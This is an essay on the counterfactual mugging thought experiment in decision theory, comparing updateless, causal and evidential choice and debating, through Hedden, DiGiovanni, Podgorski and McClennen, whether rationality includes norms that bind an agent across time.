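# Counterfactual mugging and whether updateless choice depends on norms across time

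## The case, the arithmetic and the question about time

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent knows that the coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking for the money.

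Paying looks pointless at that moment, because the $100 buys nothing. Yet before the toss almost anyone would want to be an agent who pays, since only such an agent has a chance at the $10,000. The disagreement over whether to pay bears on an older question about rationality, which is whether an agent's past, or the plans it made or would have made, can give it a reason to do something that its present information counts against.

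### Nesov's case and its conditions

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009), a short post on the online rationality forum LessWrong, set out the version of the case that later writers use. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar puzzle in 2007 and credited it to Joshua von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's puzzle, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to a traveller who would have given a beggar a penny. Giving the penny seems to gain a selfish traveller nothing that day, but a habit of giving may well pay for itself because the traveller will be on the road again tomorrow. Nesov's conditions rule out this kind of reason for giving.

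Omega is honest, and the agent knows it. The coin was tossed, and Omega would have given the $10,000 to an agent disposed to pay, so the agent cannot refuse on the grounds that Omega might be lying. The offer is also made only once, so paying the $100 neither builds a reputation nor trains a useful habit. This condition affects how people answer. LessWrong's reference entry on the case reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, argues that most people agree to pay once Omega makes such offers routinely.

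The agent also had no warning. With notice, it could have signed a contract with a third party (Nesov's example) to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. Paying $100 would then be the cheaper option on tails, and nobody would find that choice puzzling. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about a related problem, describes an extreme form of such commitment, which he calls "binding" after earlier authors. The agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should commit itself to paying if it gets the chance. In Nesov's case it had no chance, because Omega appeared after the coin had landed, and the dispute is only about an agent that made no commitment.

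A postscript makes the coin deterministic, so it lands tails in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe. This rules out the idea that paying the $100 enriches a counterpart of the agent elsewhere.

### What paying is worth

Judged ex ante, that is, from before the agent knows how the coin landed, an agent who pays on tails has an even chance of losing $100 and an even chance of gaining $10,000:

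0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent who refuses gets $0 whichever way the coin lands. Judged ex post, after the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

| | On tails | On heads | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who pays on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Agent who refuses on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ only in the probability of heads, which is one half in the first and zero in the second.

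Omega does not have to be infallible for this to work. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever way the agent is disposed. An agent who pays loses $100 on tails and receives $10,000 on heads with probability q, which comes to 5,000q − 50 dollars ex ante. An agent who refuses loses nothing on tails, and on heads it collects only when Omega errs, which comes to 5,000(1 − q). Paying is better when

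5,000q − 50 > 5,000(1 − q), that is, when q > 0.505.

So paying has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. At 75% accuracy, paying is worth $3,700 and refusing $1,250. The threshold is one half plus the price divided by twice the prize. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) uses a version with a price of $1,000 and a prize of $1,000,000, which lowers the threshold to 50.05%. The coin need not be fair either. With a perfect Omega and Nesov's stakes, paying has the higher expected value as long as the prior chance of heads was more than 1 in 101.

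The $4,950 is what a disposition to pay is worth to an agent who knows the rules of the deal but not the result of the toss. The agent in Nesov's case was never in that position, because it learned both together. Before it had heard of Omega at all, it would have had other possibilities to consider. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a disposition to pay is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a disposition to refuse is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only while p is below about 33%. Another reader answered that the case takes Omega's existence as given. That seems fair as a reading of the puzzle, but it lets the agent use one thing it has learned, that Omega is real, while setting aside another, that the coin fell tails. Anyone who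 argues for paying from the $4,950 needs to explain why the agent should treat the two facts differently.

### Why the plan and the act come apart

Agents rarely have to choose between carrying out their best plan and acting on their latest information. A few standard terms help explain why. An agent's *prior* is its set of probabilities before it takes some evidence into account, and its *posterior* is the set it has afterwards. The agent gets from prior to posterior by conditioning, which means dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

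The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. Each term is the prior probability of the observation multiplied by the expected value, given that observation, of the action the policy assigns to it. In most problems, an action affects only the term for its own observation, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation separately. That action is the same one the agent would choose after making the observation and conditioning on it, because the prior probability scales the values of all the available actions equally. For example, someone who plans in the evening to take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain will still decide to take it if they wake to that forecast and reconsider.

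Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example with more structure. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the program never updates and instead looks for the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. That policy is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is one half at the start and four ninths after one red ball is drawn. An agent that conditioned on each draw would state exactly the same probabilities.

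Counterfactual mugging is different because the agent's payoff on heads depends, through Omega's prediction, on what it would do on tails. The value of a policy here is half its payoff on tails plus half its payoff on heads. An agent who conditions on tails drops the heads term, which is the only term that favors paying. Dai makes the dependence explicit by writing the mugging as a short program with two branches. In the branch where the agent loses the toss, the program runs the agent's decision procedure and deducts $100 if the output is to pay. In the other branch, it runs Omega's prediction of that same procedure, given the same losing toss as input, and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is to pay.

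An agent is *updateless* if it chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its prior and then performs the act that this policy assigns to what it has observed. Such an agent pays Omega, while an *updateful* agent, which picks the best act under its posterior, keeps the $100. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note that an agent who selects policies can adopt the policy of conditioning on its observations, which is usually the best one, whereas an agent who always conditions cannot imitate every other policy. They conclude that agents who select policies do better wherever the two methods diverge. This asymmetry is real, but it concerns how well agents do ex ante. Someone who thinks that ex ante performance stops mattering once the coin has landed can accept all of this and still refuse to pay.

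The agent facing Omega values money the same before and after the toss. Only its information has changed, and it has handled that information by the textbook method, so the case should not be classed as weakness of will. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory compares the case to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but loses that preference as the dates approach. That reversal, however, comes from how the person weighs delay, and exponential discounting removes it.

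*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that needs only an ordinary wish to keep a secret, not a being with Omega's peculiar habits. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. A second player, who knows how Alice thinks, then estimates the chance that the card is high, and Alice loses money if the estimate is high. If her card is low, she can reduce her loss to zero by showing it. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, the second player can infer that a hidden card is high, and she then loses a full dollar. She does better on average by never showing her card, even though this means giving up the chance to lose nothing when it is low.

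### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The two leading theories of rational choice both favour refusal. The usual way to tell them apart is Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise has left it empty. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the quantity to maximize as E(U | A = a), the expected utility U given that the agent's act A is a. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so a follower of EDT takes one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the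 ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that even if the predictor is only 75% accurate, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking two is worth $251,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Sjölander writes its quantity as E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and left alone everything that the act does not influence. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, and a follower of CDT takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls one-boxing auspicious, meaning a sign of good things, and two-boxing efficacious.

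Once the coin has landed tails, both CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay Omega. Paying causes only the loss of $100, which settles the matter for CDT. EDT also recommends refusing, even though it recommends giving up a sure $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. In that problem the agent doesn't know what the opaque box contains, so its choice can be evidence about something that affects its payoff. Here the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. Paying may give it evidence that it would have won $10,000 on heads, but heads now has probability zero, so that evidence adds nothing to expected utility.

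Followers of both EDT and CDT would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's entry, an EDT agent agrees at any time before learning the result, but a CDT agent agrees only before Omega has examined it, for example by taking a detailed scan from which to simulate its behaviour. After the scan, the simulated agent will pay with some probability r, which the real agent's promises cannot change. A promise to pay therefore leaves the real agent's expected winnings on heads the same and adds an expected cost of $50. Cooper and colleagues describe the same effect in Newcomb's problem, where CDT never favours one-boxing after the agent's birth if the predictor works from its DNA at birth. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 only if the prediction varies with the policy, and a strict causal theorist will accept that it does only from a standpoint earlier than the prediction.

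### Norms at a time and norms across time

Whether an argument for paying requires the agent to be consistent with its past states or choices depends on the kind of norm behind the argument, even if the argument is put in terms of "before" and "earlier". A *synchronic* norm is a requirement of rationality that depends only on the agent's mental state at the time. A *diachronic* norm depends on how the agent's states or choices at different times fit together.

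To distinguish diachronic norms from synchronic ones, take two agents whose present mental states are identical, including their apparent memories, but whose pasts differ. If rationality can require them to act differently, it includes a diachronic norm. Suppose one agent resolved last year to pay in any case like Omega's and has since lost all trace of the resolution, while the other never considered the matter. Both now refuse to pay. If only the first has acted irrationally, the fault must lie in how its refusal fits with its past, because the two agents' present states are identical. The test wouldn't work if the agent still remembered the resolution, because a memory is part of its present state and so a synchronic norm could apply to it.

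Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, who holds that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, draws the boundary in the same place: the past can bear on what an agent ought to think, but only by way of its effect on the agent's present mental state. His main example of a diachronic norm is Conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns E should set its new probability for any hypothesis H equal to its old probability for H given E:

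P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Under this rule, two agents who are alike now can have different obligations if they started from different probabilities. Hedden adds that diachronic norms can be narrow-scope or wide-scope. A narrow-scope norm requires an agent who was in a certain state yesterday to be in a matching state today. A wide-scope norm is weaker. It forbids only the combination of yesterday's state and a failure to match it today, and leaves open which of the two was the mistake. Both count as diachronic on the test because two agents can be alike today while only one has a past that puts it in violation of the norm.

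Refusing could rest on a synchronic norm, because the agent's present evidence makes tails certain, and on tails it does better to keep the money. Paying is harder to classify. The prior behind the $4,950 might be the probabilities the agent actually had at some earlier time, in which case its history matters. But it might also be probabilities the agent can work out today by setting aside part of what it knows, in which case two agents with the same present state would reach the same answer whatever their pasts.

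Yudkowsky thought that any agent that expects to meet many problems of this kind should pay, since it would alter itself to become one that pays. He admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer, because by the time Omega asks, the agent already knows that it will not get the prize. What reason, then, could an agent who has seen tails have to hand over $100? Perhaps it has none, and it should act on its present evidence and keep the money, however much it might wish to have been the sort of agent that Omega rewards. Perhaps the reason comes from an earlier self, who would have bound the agent to pay if given the chance. Or the agent may be choosing a whole policy, in which case the loss on tails and the prize on heads are parts of a single option, and it cannot decline one without the other. Finally, the agent may care now about how things would have gone on heads, or suspect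 that it is itself the simulation that Omega is running to make the prediction.

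## The case for refusing: each moment's agent answers to its own evidence

When Omega asks for the $100, the person deciding whether to pay knows that the coin landed tails. Their earlier self might have wanted them to pay, but that self knew less and isn't the one deciding. The best case for refusing holds that the earlier self's wishes have no special authority over the person who has seen the coin, even though the two are the same person.

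### Hedden's case against norms across time

Hedden defends this picture under the name Time-Slice Rationality, where a time-slice is a person at a single moment. He denies that there are basic diachronic norms, and he holds that people's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about anyone else's attitudes. An apparent counterexample is a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day with no new evidence. This physicist seems irrational, while a hall full of physicists who disagree about the same interpretations does not. Hedden explains that the physicists in the hall have different evidence from one another. He thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, so the fickle physicist must hold beliefs that the evidence doesn't support for most of the day, and no extra norm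 linking the morning to the afternoon is needed to explain the mistake.

One of Hedden's two main arguments for the view comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a woman steps into a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both duplicates, as one of them or as neither. The duplicate in Los Angeles can work out what to believe without settling that question, because she needs only her evidence. To follow conditionalization, she would have to settle it, since the rule ties her beliefs to the earlier woman's only if they are the same person. A parallel point seems to hold for paying Omega. Suppose Omega asks the duplicate in Los Angeles for $100 after a toss that came up tails. If her reason to pay were that her earlier self would have wanted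 it, she would need a theory of personal identity to know whether she had that reason.

His other argument starts from internalism, the view that being rational means believing and acting sensibly given one's perspective. A person's perspective consists of her present mental state, so a past that has left no trace in it can't affect what is rational for her. Hedden uses an example from Frank Arntzenius. Guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea, and at the gate they replace any memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who came through the mountains should be only 50% confident of it once she is inside, because she would have the same memories either way. Conditionalization would keep her certain, since she was certain on the road and has learned nothing new about her route.

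If these arguments work, no fact about an agent's history can by itself require the agent to pay Omega.

### What an agent can choose

The usual reply is that people who ignore how their choices fit together over time can end up foreseeably worse off. For example, someone violates Conditionalization if she now thinks H is 75% likely given E but will think it only 65% likely once she learns E. A bookmaker can sell her two bets before she learns whether E is true and, if it is, a third afterwards. Each deal looks acceptable to her at the time, but she loses about $5 whatever happens.

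In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), Hedden answers arguments of this kind with an account of what an agent's options are. He defends the account at length in his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), which has a chapter of the same title. He argues that something is an option for an agent only if the agent can do it and believes that doing it is completely under its control. An agent's options must also depend only on its present beliefs and desires. A hiker who could ford a swollen creek, but seriously doubts that she could, isn't irrational if she looks for another crossing. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are just the decisions it can make at that moment. On this view, a sequence of acts spread over several years is not an option, so nobody can be irrational for having chosen a bad one.

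Hedden applies this to Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is 20 and left-wing, will inherit $100,000 at 60, and expects to be right-wing by then. The nobleman can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather give nothing than make two gifts that cancel out, but at each age he prefers to give regardless of what he does at the other, so he gives twice. Hedden compares him to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by defecting but would both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Most people don't accuse the two players of being jointly irrational, and Hedden would treat the young and old nobleman the same way. But if the young man believed he could make a decision that would hold for 40 years, he ought to decide to give early and not late, and it would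 be irrational to leave the later gift open.

Someone who refuses Omega is easier to defend than the nobleman or the bettor, who both end up with results they disprefer at every point. The agent who has seen tails prefers to keep the $100 and has no cause to regret it afterwards. Only the earlier self could object, and only if that self had considered the matter.

Hedden's account of options does not by itself rule out paying. He allows decisions to have any content, including long plans, so the agent could now decide to "always pay in cases like this". His view counts against that decision only because, on the agent's present evidence, it costs $100 and brings in nothing.

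This also makes one objection to the account less serious. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that Hedden can't require both that agents be able to take their options and that those options depend only on their mental states. It uses cases modeled on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's, in which a hidden demon would strike a person down before she could make a certain decision. What she can decide then depends on the demon as well as on her state of mind. Since such a demon is always possible, the paper concludes that Hedden's two requirements together leave nobody with any options, and it rejects the requirement about mental states. Hedden had anticipated the demon and replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone subject to it. Whoever is right, the agent facing Omega can hand over the money or keep it, and on its evidence keeping it is $100 better.

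### From Transparent Newcomb to the mugging

Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless choice in an online essay. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, meaning conflicting desires at different times. DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires us to remedy this inconsistency.

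His main example is Transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the agent sees $1,000 in the first box and $1,000,000 in the second. Taking both now gets it $1,001,000, and taking only the second gets it $1,000,000. Before looking, though, it would have wanted to be the kind of agent that takes only the second, since the predictor gives the million only to agents of that kind.

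DiGiovanni treats the agent before looking and the agent after looking as two decision-makers. They share most of their values but have different evidence, and he denies that there is any privileged standpoint on which both should agree. The later self has to take account of the earlier one only as it would any other agent with whom it might need to coordinate. Hedden's view suggests a stronger conclusion in the mugging, that the earlier self should defer to the later one. He thinks people should defer to those who have more evidence, as they do to a weather forecaster, and the agent who has seen tails knows everything its earlier self knew, plus how the coin landed. Both selves agree about what paying costs on tails. The earlier self wants the $100 paid for the sake of what happens on heads, but the later self knows that heads did not happen.

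DiGiovanni says that if the earlier self can bind the later one to take one box, it should, and no special theory is then needed to explain why the later self does so. But he argues that merely forming an intention does not oblige the later self to act on it, just as declaring support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

An obvious objection is that some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so a person who wasn't bound by past intentions could hardly do anything. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary cases either the person learns nothing relevant in between, or the intention already determines what happens and leaves nothing to decide. People do get themselves to the gym or keep a friend's secret when they'd rather not, but in those cases the earlier effort changes what the later self wants, for example through pride in a routine or guilt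 about breaking a promise. He finds it hard to imagine resolving to take one box and then feeling worse about taking both when he can see the money.

Nesov's agent had no chance to form an intention. But suppose it had heard about Omega the day before and resolved to pay. On DiGiovanni's view, that would change nothing unless the resolution either made refusal impossible or gave the agent a present desire to keep its word. This may be too simple, since a resolution can also make an act more likely without guaranteeing it. Still, if the agent is deliberating again after seeing tails, its resolution has not settled whether it will pay, and it needs a reason to pay that it can weigh now.

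Defenders of updateless choice also reply that the later self is choosing a policy ("take one box in Transparent Newcomb") that makes the most money even in that self's own judgment. DiGiovanni answers that the policy makes the most money only when judged by someone uncertain about what the boxes contain. The later self knows what they contain, so the reply assumes that this self should judge from the prior, which is the point in dispute. The same objection applies to the mugging, because the $4,950 expected gain from paying assumes even odds on the coin. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from soon after Nesov's, raises the question of where those odds come from. An agent that has heard Omega's report no longer assigns even odds to the coin.

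DiGiovanni is right that citing the policy's average payoff doesn't settle the dispute, but his own position is open to the same charge of begging the question. He says he sees no independent reason to measure winning from any perspective but the agent's own, by which he means its perspective now, after it has seen the evidence. Someone who thinks an agent wins by following the best policy will want an argument for using that perspective too.

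The refuser has a stronger position in the mugging than in Transparent Newcomb. If the predictor in Transparent Newcomb is perfect, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees the million, so an agent that sees it and takes both has reason to wonder whether it has misunderstood its situation. In the mugging, Omega asks for the $100 on tails regardless of what it predicted, so refusing is consistent with everything the agent has observed. The rewards also differ. An agent that takes one box in Transparent Newcomb gets a million dollars, while an agent that pays Omega loses $100 and, as *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates, nothing else in reality changes.

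### Parfit's hitchhiker and the price of binding

Refusal looks much less attractive in the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller without cash is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him there. Once they arrive, she is safe and he cannot make her pay, so paying would only lose her money. An agent that acts only on its present evidence would therefore refuse to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves such agents in the desert.

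In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Joe Carlsmith says that while still in the desert, he would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay in the city. With the bomb in place, paying would obviously be sensible. So why not just pay without the bomb?

DiGiovanni answers with a comparison. Suppose the traveller's mother, who cares about her child's survival as much as the child does, meets the traveller and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it, because her child is already safe. The traveller in the city is in the same position regarding her own survival. The bomb matters because it changes the later self's options, so that keeping the money means losing an arm. Without the bomb, the earlier self has no way to "simply pay", because paying is the later self's decision.

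The comparison persuades partly because it leaves out the prediction. The driver stopped because of what he expected the traveller to do, and he had no expectations about her mother. If he had stopped only because he foresaw that the mother would burn $5, her disposition to burn it would have saved her child's life, and it would seem less odd to think that she should. DiGiovanni could still say that the child is safe whether or not she burns the money, but that restates his original position, which the example no longer supports.

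Carlsmith's question also suggests that being able to keep commitments without a bomb is very useful. Hedden's view allows for this. He discusses a professor who turns down an invitation to write an article because he believes he would accept and then never write it. If the professor really is weak-willed, and weakness of will is irrational, Hedden thinks the failure lies in the professor's inability to control his later self. Turning down the invitation was still the right decision. Similarly, a traveller who can't commit herself to paying lacks an ability that could save her life, but that doesn't mean she decides badly if she keeps the money once she is in the city.

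So it can be rational to refuse Omega even though it would have been rational to bind oneself to pay. Both verdicts follow from the rule of taking the available option with the highest expected value on one's present evidence. Before the toss, binding is worth $4,950, so an agent offered a binding contract for a $1,000 fee should sign it, for an expected gain of $3,950. After tails, an agent that never signed is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it should refuse. The verdicts would conflict only if they concerned the same choice on the same evidence, or if some further principle made an act rational whenever it would have been rational to bind oneself to it.

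DiGiovanni goes further and grants that an earlier self might benefit from convincing itself that updateless choice is rational. In his view, Time-Slice Rationality defines what winning is, and an agent may win more by that standard if it believes something else. Hedden makes a similar point about people who overrate their own talents, who tend to be happier and more successful. That may be a reason to want the illusion, but it doesn't make an accurate view of one's talents irrational. DiGiovanni worries that people who adopt the updateless view may overestimate how far their intentions commit them. They would then lose out by acting against their present evidence, without getting the benefits of a real commitment.

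### Podgorski's defence of norms over time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, is willing to grant that what a person ought to believe at a given moment depends only on her mental state at that moment, but he denies that this rules out diachronic norms. He thinks Hedden makes the same mistake about rationality that Zeno made about motion, which is to assume that whatever doesn't happen at an instant doesn't happen at all. Zeno argued that an arrow in flight never moves, because at each instant it only occupies its own space. A person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over a stretch of time, and Podgorski thinks some norms of thought may also be ones that a person can violate only over time. He proposes that they govern processes such as reasoning and belief formation, in which earlier mental states cause later ones.

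In one of Podgorski's examples, his friend Minnie promises to come to his party. She is a habitual liar, so her promises are normally good evidence that she will stay away. But she is also superstitious and always keeps promises she makes on the 13th, which is today. Podgorski begins to form the belief that she will come, but he forgets the date at the moment the belief is complete. His evidence at that moment supports the opposite belief, yet it seems wrong to criticize him for the one he has formed. In another example, lightning interrupts one woman halfway through a piece of good reasoning, while elsewhere a second bolt puts another woman's brain into exactly the state needed to finish it. Their mental states, taken in sequence, match those of someone who reasoned straight through, but neither woman has formed a belief in response to her evidence.

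The examples make a good case that some assessments of rationality concern processes and not only moments, but they don't support paying. An agent that hears about the deal and the toss, thinks it over and keeps its $100 has completed an ordinary piece of reasoning from all its evidence. Podgorski objects to the alternative belief in a variant of Minnie's case because forming it would mean "treating perfectly good evidence as though it had no weight". An updateless agent does something very like this when it learns that the coin landed tails. A diachronic norm would require payment only if it tied the agent's decision to an earlier plan or set of probabilities, and norms on reasoning don't do that by themselves.

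Podgorski also doubts Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with the fickle physicist. If a person's evidence depends on what he believes or knows, wild changes of belief can change his evidence too, so each new opinion might fit the evidence he has at the time. This is a difficulty for Hedden, but the case for refusing Omega doesn't depend on resolving it, because the agent has an honest report that the coin landed tails, and that is evidence on any reasonable account.

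### Why ignoring the past can look irrational

If there are no diachronic norms, it is strange that people so readily see violations of them. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain this with two game shows. In one, a contestant chooses between two boxes, one containing a beach holiday and the other a ski holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she adds a $50 voucher to that box. A moment later she changes her mind and takes the ski holiday without the voucher. In the other show, a die has determined which box holds which of two holidays. The contestant puts her $50 voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing her favourite, learns that her favourite is in the other box, and takes that one instead. Both contestants miss out on $50 they could have had, but only the first seems irrational.

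Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, whereas the second could hide nothing, because the audience knew about the die. People depend on cooperation, so they want to look like predictable partners with good judgment. He argues that they have come to want a flattering and believable story about themselves for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. The first contestant acts against this desire while she has it, so her mistake is synchronic, although it looks like a failure to fit her choices together over time.

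This explanation fits the mugging fairly well. An agent that refuses resembles the contestant who lost to the die, since chance went against it and paying would only add to its loss. The hitchhiker who accepts a lift and then keeps the money makes a much worse partner, which may be why paying the driver seems more compelling than paying Omega. The explanation also gives some people a reason to pay. If someone wants, when asked, to be a person who honours the deals she would have agreed to, she can satisfy that desire for $100. An agent that cares only about money has no such desire. Doody considers such an agent, an asocial alien, and argues that people should distrust their sense that it is irrational, because they formed their intuitions by dealing with one another.

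### What refusal requires besides

Rejecting diachronic norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusing. An agent that obeys Conditionalization, a diachronic norm, also refuses. And an agent that recognizes no norms across time might still have a reason to pay, based on what it cares about now. Suppose it cares about how it would have fared on heads, and values a dollar there at some fraction w of a dollar in the actual world. Paying is then worth 10,000w − 100, which is positive whenever w is more than one hundredth. Hedden's arguments don't count against such an agent, since they concern what rationality can require and leave open what people may care about.

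A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's essay describes an agent that accepts both Time-Slice Rationality and functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. This agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where it can't see what the opaque box contains. By the reader's account, it still refuses to pay Omega, even if it accepts that its choice and Omega's prediction are linked, because the self that has seen tails doesn't care about the other branch.

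DiGiovanni's case for refusal therefore relies on two further premises: that the later self should rank its options by the evidence it has now, and that it cares only about what actually happens. The second premise is hard to deny for an agent that simply wants money, since it can never spend what it would have won on heads. The first is easier to challenge. A defender of updateless choice could accept everything Hedden says about time and still hold that the agent must rank its options by a prior it can work out now. The arguments against norms across time would give no reason to reject that requirement.

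## Paying because an earlier self would have committed to it

People who would pay Omega often say that before the toss they would have promised to pay, so they should pay now. The strength of this explanation depends on whether they did promise. An agent that bound itself can justify the binding with ordinary decision theory. If it only made a plan, it also needs the claim that plans have some authority over its later choices. If it never thought about Omega, it has to explain why it should pay $100 because of a commitment it never made.

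### Binding oneself while there is still time

Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Omega will some day offer it the deal at Nesov's stakes. Binding itself to pay is then worth 0.001 × $4,950, or $4.95, so the agent should do so if it costs less than that. As when buying insurance, the agent compares its current options using its current probabilities. This choice is rational under both CDT and EDT as long as Omega has not yet examined the agent.

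A commitment about Omega's coin would not cover similar deals that the agent hasn't thought of. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a broader commitment that would. The agent decides once to handle every future problem the way it would now want to commit to handling it, if it knew about the problem. When an agent that follows some decision theory X rewrites itself in this way, writers on LessWrong call the resulting agent Son of X. Son of CDT pays Omega if Omega makes its prediction after the rewriting, even though an agent that still followed CDT would refuse after seeing tails.

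None of this requires a norm across time. Rewriting itself is an option the agent has today, and it ranks that option by X, like any other. Hedden could approve of every step. When Omega later asks for the money, the agent pays because of the mental state it is in at that time. A second agent that never rewrote itself is in a different mental state, so if the two ought to act differently, the difference needn't come from their pasts.

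A 2010 LessWrong post argued that self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory. An agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow would choose to rewrite itself today into an agent that pays. A theory that recommends refusing is therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning that its own followers would replace it if they could. This argument is attractive because it starts from whatever theory the agent already accepts. A follower of CDT can keep all its views about causes and still see a reason to become an agent that pays.

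But those views carry over into the successor. Suppose Omega scans an agent on Monday and makes its prediction, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the coin lands tails on Wednesday. *Disentangling four motivations* points out that Son of CDT refuses to pay, because Tuesday's rewriting can't have caused Monday's prediction. Son of EDT can still pay, because the rewriting was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

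The argument gives an unprepared agent no reason to pay Omega. *Disentangling four motivations* describes such an agent as "born into" the problem, and notes that becoming Son of X at that point wouldn't justify paying. The agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so it does best to rewrite itself to commit to all later deals but not this one. The 2010 post accepted a similar limit for agents that never had an earlier chance to commit, though its author later changed their mind about it.

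Showing that it was rational to become an agent that pays also doesn't show that paying is rational. Derek Parfit illustrated this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. A follower of CDT can think of Son of CDT in the same way. By CDT's standard, it was right to create an agent that hands $100 to Omega, but handing over the $100 is still a mistake.

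The self-modification argument therefore explains why agents that modified themselves in advance will pay, and the refuser has no reason to dispute this. The disagreement is about whether an agent that is still free to refuse should pay.

### Plans that keep their authority

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of being able to bind oneself. One is having an extra option, an act available now that leads straight to the outcome of following the whole plan. The other is having extra willpower, so that an agent who makes a plan always goes through with it. He observes that willpower is no use to an agent who follows standard decision theory at every step. If the plan agrees with the theory throughout, the agent would have done the same things anyway. If the plan includes a step that the theory forbids, the agent won't take that step, because taking it would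 mean no longer following the theory.

So resolve can help only if a person can sometimes rationally carry out a plan that she would reject if she considered the next step afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this view in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, calling it resolute choice. Its rival is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan it expects to carry out. Parfit's hitchhiker shows the difference. A sophisticated traveller foresees that she won't pay once she is safe in the city. She can't choose to ride and then pay, so the driver leaves her in the desert. A resolute traveller adopts the plan of riding and paying. In the city, she treats having adopted it as a decisive reason to pay.

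To do this, she has to give up a principle that McClennen calls separability. Separability requires an agent to rank the options remaining at any choice exactly as it would if it had come to them with no history. The resolute traveller's ranking depends on the plan she is partway through. McClennen defends this on practical grounds, since an agent that can rely on its own plans does better than a sophisticated one and doesn't have to spend anything on contracts or bombs. On his view, paying the driver is rational because the traveller adopted the best plan open to her at the time, and nothing has happened since that the plan failed to allow for.

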